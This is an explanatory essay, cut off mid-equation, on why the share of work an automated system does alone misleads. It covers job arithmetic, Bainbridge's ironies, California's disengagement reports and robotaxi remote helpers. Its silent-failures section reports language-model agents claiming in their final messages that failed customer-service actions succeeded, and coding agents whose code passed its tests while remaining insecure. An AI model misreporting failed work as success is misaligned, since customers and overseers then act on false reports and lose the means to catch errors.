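# Why the share of work an AI agent completes alone is a misleading measure of its capability

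## What it means for an agent to do a share of the work alone

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each action. Self-driving cars and AI agents are both examples. In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action (such as editing a file or looking up an order), reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Few autonomous systems work entirely unaided. A safety driver may briefly take the wheel, or a support worker may step into a chat. Developers, buyers and regulators therefore often describe a system by its autonomy share, the fraction of miles, minutes, steps or tasks it handles without human help.

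The software company Intercom sells an agent called Fin that answers customer-service questions. Intercom says that more than 7,000 teams use Fin and that its average resolution rate is 67%. A buyer can't conclude from that rate alone that Fin can do two-thirds of the job, which is a claim about capability, or that staff will have two-thirds less to do, which is a claim about labour. The reasons are mostly arithmetic.

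### The definition and its weights

Divide the work into units and number them. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the system handled unit $i$ alone and 0 if it did not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that unit: its length in miles, its duration in minutes, or simply 1 if every unit counts the same. Then

$$\text{autonomy share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Whatever the system fails at or hands to a person is the remainder.

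How much a failure lowers the share of work done alone depends on how the work is weighted. Suppose a car drives itself for 98 miles of open freeway in 90 minutes, and a person then drives it through two miles of construction zone in another 10 minutes. The car did 98% of the trip alone measured by miles and 90% measured by minutes. If the unit is the stretch of road, it did one of two, and if the unit is the whole trip, it did none.

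Leaving units out is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and it can change the figure just as much. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher explains a change that Intercom made to its reports in mid-2026, using an invented client who had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin resolved 250 of them, which is 25% of all conversations, 33% of the 750 where Fin was active and 50% of the 500 where it had a chance to answer. Intercom used to report the 33% as the resolution rate and now reports the 50%. The change has a sensible purpose, since a client who tells the agent to pass every billing question to staff should not conclude that it is bad at billing questions, but it raises the rate in this example by half without any change in what the agent did.

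Neither length nor frequency measures failure cost, the loss that one failure causes in money, harm or human repair time. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives an example from aviation. Cruise takes 57% of flying time but accounted for 10% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while final approach and landing together take 4% of the time and accounted for 48%. A fatal accident is therefore about 70 times as likely in a minute of final approach or landing as in a minute of cruise. An autopilot that flew everything except final approach and landing would have an autonomy share of 96% by minutes, but the crew would still fly the phases where almost half of the fatal accidents happen.

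Counting accidents is also an imperfect measure, because some kill many more people than others. The three fatal accidents in the main part of the climb, after the crew has retracted the flaps, killed 347 people on board, an average of 116 each, while the 15 in final approach and landing killed 435, or 29 each. That part of the climb takes 14% of the flying time and accounts for 10% of the fatal accidents but 31% of the deaths on board. There were only 31 fatal accidents in total, and Boeing's time shares are estimates for a 90-minute flight; cruise takes up a larger share of a longer one. The aircraft also had crews, so the accidents show where flying is dangerous, not where an autopilot would go wrong.

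### From steps to whole jobs

A customer usually wants a finished job, but many autonomy shares measure the steps an agent completes alone. To work out the share of jobs it finishes alone, we also need to know whether its failures are concentrated in a few jobs or spread across many.

An agent whose autonomy share by steps is 95% needs a person's help with 100 of the 2,000 steps in 100 jobs of 20 steps each. The number of jobs it finishes alone depends on how those 100 steps are distributed. If each job contains exactly one of them, the agent finishes no job alone. If they fill five jobs from beginning to end, it finishes 95 alone. If every step has the same 5% chance of needing help, independently of the other steps, the chance that a job needs none is $0.95^{20}$, so the agent finishes about 36 alone.

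The general bounds take two lines. Let $s$ be the share of steps done alone and $n$ the number of steps per job, so that the number of steps needing help is $n(1-s)$ per job on average. Each such step can spoil at most one job, so the share of whole jobs done alone is at least $1 - n(1-s)$, or zero if that is negative. And one job can absorb at most $n$ such steps, so at least a fraction $1-s$ of the jobs must contain some. Hence

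$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-s)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{share of whole jobs done alone} \;\le\; s$$

For jobs of 20 steps this gives:

| Steps done alone | Whole jobs, at least | Whole jobs, if failures are independent | Whole jobs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

An agent that completes 95% of steps alone may finish no jobs alone, while one that completes 99% must finish a fairly large share of them. But that minimum depends on the length of the job. If each job has 100 steps, an agent can complete 99% of steps alone and still finish no jobs alone.

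Treating steps as independent is more a convenience than a description of how work goes. An agent that misreads the specification at step 3 will probably get much of what follows wrong too, which concentrates the failed steps in a few jobs. If every job at a company includes one approval that only a manager can give, the steps the agent fails are spread as evenly as possible. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume independence in their economic model of a firm that divides a sequence of steps between workers and AI, and they multiply the steps' success rates in the same way. In their model, a person needs to check only the last step of an unbroken run of AI steps, so a longer run saves checking but is less likely to come out right as a whole.

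Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each AI-friendly step takes a worker 8 units of time by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 6 units for prompting and checking, and 70% of attempts succeed, so the expected time is about 8.6 units and the firm does better by hand. When the two AI-friendly steps are adjacent, an attempt at both still takes 6 units because one check covers them. Only 49% of attempts succeed, but the expected time is about 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. The firm therefore gives AI half of the steps when the AI-friendly ones are adjacent and none when they alternate with the hard ones, although the steps are identical. The researchers also examined records of real business processes and found that, among workflows with the same share of AI-suitable steps, AI did less of the work where those steps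 were more scattered.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole product. They argue that the structure of the bottlenecks is what matters and that the average over tasks is misleading. Both papers are about forecasting the effect of AI on jobs, and both use models built to make tasks depend on one another. When tasks are separate, as with unrelated support questions, the average is much less misleading.

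### The limit on speed-up

Suppose an agent removes a share $s$ of a job's working time and the rest is unchanged. A job that took time $T$ now takes $(1-s)T$, so it goes at most $1/(1-s)$ times faster, however fast the agent is. Removing half of the time gives a factor of 2, removing 90% gives 10, and removing 95% gives 20. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

The formula needs the share of working time, which is easy to confuse with the share of steps. If an hour's job has 19 steps of one minute each and one of 41 minutes, an agent that does the 19 short steps has done 95% of the steps but 32% of the work by time. The job can then go about 1.5 times as fast, whereas putting 95% into the formula would give 20 times.

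The other condition, that the rest of the work stays as it was, also seldom holds exactly. In the example from Demirer and colleagues, the steps that go to AI account for 16 of the 28 units the whole workflow takes by hand, so the formula allows a factor of 2.3. But the worker still has to prompt, check and retry, so the total falls only to about 24 units, a factor of 1.15.

### Bainbridge's ironies

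The formula also holds only if people do the remaining work as well as they did before. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons to doubt that they will. The paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who want to remove the unreliable human operator automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit a person.

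The person is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Something is usually wrong when the machine fails, so the operator then needs more skill than average. Watching is difficult too. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most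 successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

As the autonomy share rises, each remaining failure may do more damage, because the person who has to deal with it is out of practice and does not know the situation. The share can then overstate progress even if the agent has not become worse at anything.

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies of operators and did not measure how large the effect is. Recent work on AI adds some evidence. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better in practice sessions and then worse in exams without it. That finding concerns people who never acquired a skill, which is a little different from experts losing one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects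 studies closer to the case of Bainbridge's operators, which report fading skills and reduced vigilance among people who use AI for long periods.

Bainbridge's argument, however, is about automating the easy part of a job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a model by the economists Autor and Thompson in which automation raises the expertise an occupation demands if the machine takes the least expert tasks, and lowers it if the machine takes the most expert ones. If an agent proves a theorem and leaves a person to format the paper, the person has the easy part. One therefore has to check what work remains before assuming it is the hard part.

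### Failures that nobody notices

So far we have assumed that $a_i$ is correct, meaning that whoever compiles the figure knows which units went well. A silent failure is an error that nobody notices at the time. Nobody steps in, so the unit is recorded as work done alone, and the error raises the autonomy share. Bainbridge saw an early form of this problem in process control, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault until the fault can no longer be controlled, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

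Agents built on language models often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of a customer-service test in which software compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents, which used models from around the start of 2026, failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those, or 36%, the agent's last message told the customer that the action had gone through. Counting those 616 as completed would raise the success rate over all runs from 82% to 89%. Agents made these false claims in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the current state. Advani warns that one such setting is too few to establish that the checking caused the lower rate.

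Commercial definitions can allow the same error. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* page defines a "hard" resolution as one that usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, and a "soft" one as requiring only that the customer leaves without asking for more help. In a customer's forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom staff confirm that the company bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help. That count can therefore include customers who gave up in annoyance along with those who left happy.

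Silent failures also occur where there are automatic checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents on security-related tasks. In these cases, the code passed its tests but was insecure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned wrong data without an error message. Agents without safeguards passed on a wrong answer in 74% of runs, and attaching a warning to the suspect data barely helped. Adding a short instruction that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut wrong answers after a warning from 70% to 18%.

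It is harder to find out how long such an error can last outside a test. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports on a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs, with some 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automatic tests. In eight weeks, 22 incidents set off no usable alarm and went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the agent's output eventually caught about 70% of them. In one incident, an error page got into the stored data, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu wrote up only silent incidents on a single system, so the study gives no failure rate. But the long delays are a reason to distrust any autonomy share computed on the day the work was done.

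### Where the share works well

Under the right conditions, the autonomy share is a good measure, as an example from the US Postal Service shows. When a sorting machine cannot read an address, it sends a picture of the envelope to a clerk, who types the address in. In the 1990s, according to USPS (2024), the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses, and the clerks worked in 55 centres. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' magazine, reports that there were about 32,000 clerks at one time. By 2024 the machines could read about 99% of addresses, and one centre remained, with about 730 employees. Part of the fall came from people sending fewer handwritten letters, but the labour still fell roughly as one would expect from the rise in the machines' share.

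It worked because an unreadable address is easy to notice and quick to fix. The machine rejects the picture, a clerk types for a few seconds, and the next envelope is unaffected. When failures are like this, the autonomy share measures how much labour a system removes, provided the work is weighted by working time. The question for each case that follows, from self-driving cars to coding agents, is how closely its failures resemble the unreadable envelope. If they are concentrated in the dangerous or expensive part of the work, or nobody notices them, the share can rise for years while the agent gets no better at the work that still needs a person.

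## California's count of miles between human takeovers

From 2014 until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report how many miles the cars drove in autonomous mode each year and how often a fault or safety concern caused a return to manual driving, known as a disengagement. Newspapers and campaigners have used miles per disengagement to rank the companies. That number depends on which roads a company chooses and how readily its safety drivers take over, as well as on the car's ability, so going 20,000 miles between takeovers does not by itself show that a car is nearly ready to do without a driver.

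### What the companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the section of the California Code of Regulations that set the rule, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. In a test without a driver, a deactivation counts if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires it. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The company also had to report each vehicle's autonomous miles for each month.

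The test driver decided on the spot whether to take over. The company then decided whether safety had required it and compiled its own report. The scope of the rule was also unclear. The definition covers only deactivations prompted by a failure or required for safety, but in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules it adopted in 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If one company read the rule that way and a competitor did not, the competitor's cars would look better for that reason alone.

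The count also leaves out planned manual driving. Suppose a company tells its drivers to take the wheel before every construction zone. On the narrower reading, these handovers are not disengagements and the miles inside the zone are not autonomous miles, so neither number includes the hardest part of the route. Planned manual driving can be a large part of testing. According to Claims Journal, the self-driving company Aurora covered 39,729 test miles in 2019, and a person drove about two-thirds of them.

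The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when the cars drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless. Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service under a deployment permit. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 22 million a year, so the count left out most of its driving.

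The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes a liability measure backed by Uber, compared them anyway in a statement about Nuro, Uber's robotaxi partner. Its figures for 2025 are:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
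| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to 4.7 million, close to the state's total for testing with a safety driver, so they presumably leave out the driverless tests. At face value, Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's, though 20 events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 the year before. Its cars may have become worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or started testing less mature software. The law firm Fenwick (2020) quotes the reporter Jack Stewart as saying that a company can try out its newest and buggiest software in California, near its headquarters, while a stable version carries passengers in Arizona.

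### Objections from the companies, and the case for the reports

Companies had been complaining about such rankings for years. In 2019 Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, and Cruise's averaged 12,221, up 134% in a year. When the DMV released these figures, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief technology officer, had already called it a "myth" that disengagements are a meaningful signal of whether a car is ready for commercial use. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, told reporters that the measure creates an odd incentive because test drivers feel pressure from the count while deciding what to do.

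All three companies had a lot at stake. Claims Journal reported that some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion, and that Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, had spoken of a trillion-dollar American market for driverless rides. Aurora was moving its testing into simulation, which the reports did not count, so any ranking based on road miles made it look small. Waymo and Cruise's objection is more credible, however, because the figures put them well ahead of most competitors. Waymo had been less dismissive a year earlier. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, notes that Waymo had published a blog post reporting that its figure had risen from 5,600 miles to 11,000.

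Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the objections were valid and others "disingenuous". The companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but the rule already required them to describe the circumstances of every disengagement, and McPherson believed they were not doing so adequately.

Cruise's later history supports Vogt's point. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. One crash four years later does not refute the 2019 figure, but a good rate with safety drivers in the car evidently did not guarantee that the cars, or the company, would behave well without them.

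The best argument for the reports was that they were, according to Claims Journal, the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Few other states required any reporting, and Fenwick found that the safety reports some companies published voluntarily read more like promotional material. Outsiders could also analyze the data for each vehicle. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) followed the test cars for 24 months from December 2017, treating disengagements much as an engineer would treat a machine's repeated breakdowns. Waymo and Cruise had each driven more than a million miles, with around 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles.

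The numbers were also good enough to distinguish companies that were very far apart. In 2018, Apple's cars averaged about one mile per disengagement and Waymo's about 11,000, a gap that differences in roads or in drivers' caution could hardly explain. Such differences could explain the 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise in 2019, because Cruise did all of its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs and on freeways.

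### Easy miles and hard miles

The choice of roads can greatly affect a company's average miles between disengagements. For example, Company X might have one disengagement per 10,000 miles on freeways and one per 500 miles in the city. Company Y might drive twice as far between disengagements on both, but do most of its driving in the city. Y's overall average could then be worse than X's if X drives mostly on freeways.

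| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement on freeways | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles per disengagement in the city | 500 | 1,000 |
| Freeway miles driven | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| City miles driven | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected disengagements | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 | 0.05 + 9 = 9.05 |
| Miles per disengagement overall | about 3,400 | about 1,100 |

Company X scores three times as high as Company Y although its cars are half as good on every road. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In general, if a company drives $m_k$ miles on roads of type $k$ and has $r_k$ disengagements per mile there, then

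$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{\sum_k m_k}{\sum_k m_k r_k}$$

The rates $r_k$ describe how the cars perform on each type of road, and the company chooses the miles $m_k$. A fair comparison of two companies uses the same $m_k$ for both. If each drove 5,000 miles on freeways and 5,000 in the city, X would score about 950 and Y about 1,900, the twofold difference we started with.

A company can also appear to make progress by changing where it drives. If X shifts its driving to 9,900 freeway miles and 100 city miles, its score rises from about 3,400 to about 8,400 with no change to the cars. If it keeps its old routes and makes its cars twice as good in the city, the score rises only to about 5,300. This gives companies a reason to avoid the city, where their cars most need the practice. According to Fenwick, some in the industry have accused competitors of gradually shifting to easier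 miles so that their figures look like progress.

California's reports lacked the data needed to correct for this. A company had to give the type of road for each disengagement, but it reported its miles only by vehicle and month. An outsider could see that most of a company's disengagements happened on city streets, but couldn't tell whether those streets were difficult for its cars or the cars simply drove there most of the time.

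Even a split between freeway and city miles would be coarse. The situations covered by a single rate need to be similar, and an open freeway has little in common with one under repair. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such failures would barely change an average over all freeway miles.

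### When safety drivers take over

Templeton writes that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so they often do it when there is no need. How often they do this depends on their training and their trust in the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the underlying system has not changed. Engineers can also change the threshold at which the software hands control to the driver.

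Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles and gets into 10 situations that would end in a crash if nobody took over and 90 that would only make a careful driver uneasy. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt records 100 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. Another company tests the same car on the same roads but tells its drivers to wait until they are fairly sure they need to take over. If they do so in all 10 dangerous situations and 20 of the others, the company records one disengagement per 3,333 miles. The second company scores more than three times as high, even though its policy is riskier because its drivers may eventually wait too long.

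Silent failures also happen on the road, for example when a car drifts out of its lane on an empty street and corrects itself before the driver notices.

The companies' explanations help only a little in distinguishing precautionary takeovers from responses to danger. Fenwick found that "perception discrepancy" was the most common explanation in the reports and could cover anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous software fault. Toyota's research institute almost always wrote "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which could describe nearly any takeover, whereas Pony.ai described each of its disengagements in detail.

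*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier analyses of the reports. One found that software-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, and another found that driver-initiated ones remained frequent. The review attributes the frequent driver takeovers to a continuing lack of trust in the cars. A standing instruction to take over at any doubt would also keep them frequent, and the count would then stop improving even if the cars kept improving.

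*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with the state's crash records. It found 41 crashes that involved a disengagement and sorted them by cause, using its own categories because the state did not require uniform terms. It attributed none of the 41 disengagements to a fault in perception, hardware or software. This is limited evidence of the cars' reliability, because the causes come from the companies' own descriptions and safety drivers may have caught the dangerous software faults before they led to a crash. Some disengagements that companies described in their crash reports were also missing from their disengagement reports.

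### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A better way to tell whether a driver took over out of caution or because of danger is to simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo does this. The simulation starts from the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it up to the disengagement, then predicts what the car would have done over the next few seconds with the software still in control. Waymo runs this analysis for every disengagement, looking for collisions and near misses, and uses the results to fix particular faults and to estimate how well its cars perform overall.

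Templeton lists what such a replay can show. The driver may have been overcautious, or another road user may have caused the trouble. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have hurt nobody this time, such as leaving its lane with no one alongside. Or it may have been about to hit something, and then it matters how severe the crash would have been, from a scrape to a death.

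In the example of two companies with the same car, a perfect replay would show 10 averted crashes in 100,000 miles for both, however cautious their drivers were. Averted crashes, unlike raw disengagements, can also be meaningfully compared with human driving. Templeton estimates that American drivers have a minor knock about every 100,000 miles and a crash they report to the police about every 500,000. With one averted crash per 10,000 miles, the car in the example would be about ten times as likely as a human driver to hit something.

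Real replays are less certain, because they depend on a model of how people would have reacted. A cyclist might have braked, or swerved into the car's path. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that it is difficult to predict how even a typical human driver will behave. Waymo checks its simulations' assumptions on a closed course, and holds that neither simulation nor road driving alone is enough to judge whether a car is ready. A replay of a few seconds would also miss slower harms, such as a stalled car that holds up an ambulance. Only the company has the recordings, so outsiders can't check its results.

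### What replaced the reports

California has abolished disengagement reports. The DMV announced the new rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and the new reporting duties began 120 days later, in late August. The Teamsters union has sued over the part of the rules that allows driverless heavy trucks, CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

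The California DMV published its formal proposal in April 2025, then dropped disengagement reports from it after comments from the industry. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons and that other events are more closely related to safety. The DMV agreed, concluding that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

In tests with a safety driver, a company must now report each time the driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For driverless cars, it must report immobilizations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. A car that waits for a remote helper's advice and then drives on may not count. Companies must also report miles,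 crashes and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. According to the State Assembly, all these duties except the braking reports also apply to commercial services, which the disengagement reports left out.

The new rules partly solve the problem of driver caution, since a nervous driver's takeover no longer counts if nothing was wrong with the system. They also require companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't omit one because its own simulation ended harmlessly. But someone still has to decide what counts as a system failure. The State Assembly's summary of the definition refers to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If the software is working normally but misjudges one cyclist's speed, a company might conclude that it has no malfunction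 to report, even though safety drivers are there to catch this kind of error.

San Francisco's transport agency raised a similar concern before the DMV adopted the rules (SFMTA, 2025). It called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. It also pointed out that almost no San Francisco streets except freeways have a speed limit as high as 35 miles per hour, so the braking rule would miss most of the city where companies had done the largest share of their driving.

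The agency had also asked for mileage by county and large city, to compare safety in different surroundings, but the DMV did not add it. Under the rules the California DMV adopted, a company reports the location of each system failure to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, which is within about ten metres. But it still reports its miles without saying what kind of road they were on, so Company X would still look better than Company Y. The DMV does consider road conditions when it grants permits for heavy trucks. A truck company may count some test miles from other states towards a driverless permit, but only if the roads, speeds, weather and traffic there are comparable to those in its planned Californian operation.

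## Driverless taxis and the people who help them remotely

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it covers all its miles in automated mode. But taxi companies employ people who respond remotely to the cars' requests for help, and sometimes a car stays where it is until someone responds. A fleet can therefore have an autonomy share of 100% by miles and still block a city's streets when too few helpers are free, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

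### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request to a human helper. The helper answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. The software does all the steering and braking. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so a delay in the connection is much more dangerous.

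Early in 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how they use remote helpers. Aurora (2026) replied that its helpers cannot drive its trucks, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should pull off the road safely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, but a helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

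Waymo's helpers wait in a pool until a car sends a request, and do not watch the cars in the meantime. A request may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In its letter to Markey, Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure of its software, because a car may send one even when it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. This is a good reason not to count every request as a failure. A better measure would be how often a car has to wait for a person, but Waymo treats its figures on remote help as trade secrets.

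The Office of Senator Markey asked each company 14 questions, including how often its vehicles request remote help. Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox did not give that figure in their replies. May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead, much as others had argued about disengagements. Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

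### How many cars one helper can serve

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was more open in November 2023, though only after the New York Times reported that its staff often had to step in. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* cites a company spokesperson as saying that a remote help session began every four to five miles and that there was one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. Cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need it, for example when construction blocked the way.

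Vogt thought the share of time that cars needed help, 2–4%, was low enough that reducing it further would save little money. But one helper would spend 30% of their time on 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, and 80% on 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time. A helper could therefore be busy for most of a shift even though each car drove without help at least 96% of the time.

These figures are for a service that no longer exists. Cruise had already suspended driverless operations nationwide after the October 2023 crash that led to the loss of its Californian permit, and Vogt resigned that November, as The Robot Report covered. General Motors, which had invested billions of dollars in Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

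Waymo appears to depend less on remote helpers than Cruise did. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per helper, two to three times Cruise's ratio. The comparison is rough, because some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked, and the 70 helpers include specialists who deal with collisions and the police. Waymo was also giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides per hour of helper time. Remote help therefore adds very little labour to a ride on an average day.

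### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it sends a helper a request to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

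According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights, that some were due to ordinary congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car,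 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

A stopped car drives no miles, so none of these stops reduced the share of miles that the cars drove in automated mode. Counting how the stops ended also leaves out how long the cars blocked traffic. A car that blocks an intersection for 20 minutes, gets its answer and drives away still counts toward the 96%. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

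The city's account gives a better idea of the disruption. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, but believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

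Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge". Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, who disputed that this was an edge case, saying "California loses power all the time". The scale may have been new to Waymo, but its hotline had had problems before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes during another emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

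### How a small average turns into a long queue

Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, and from the mileage it expects. This works well when cars run into trouble independently, because when one car needs help, the others usually don't. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each car needs one minute of help after every hour of driving, or less than 2% of its time. On average, about 16 helpers are busy. If the company employs 30, nearly twice as many, and the cars need help independently of one another, requests will exceed its capacity less than 0.1% of the time.

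Now suppose that the power fails in part of the city, and that the 300 cars there need a minute of help after every five minutes of driving. Serving them and the other 700 without delay would take about 61 helpers. With only 30, a queue forms and grows until the waiting cars, which send no new requests, bring demand down to what the helpers can handle. Let $W$ be the number of minutes that a car stands still for each request, including the minute of help. If helpers answer requests in the order they arrive, the queue settles where

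$$\frac{300 \times 60}{5+W} + \frac{700 \times 60}{60+W} = 30 \times 60$$

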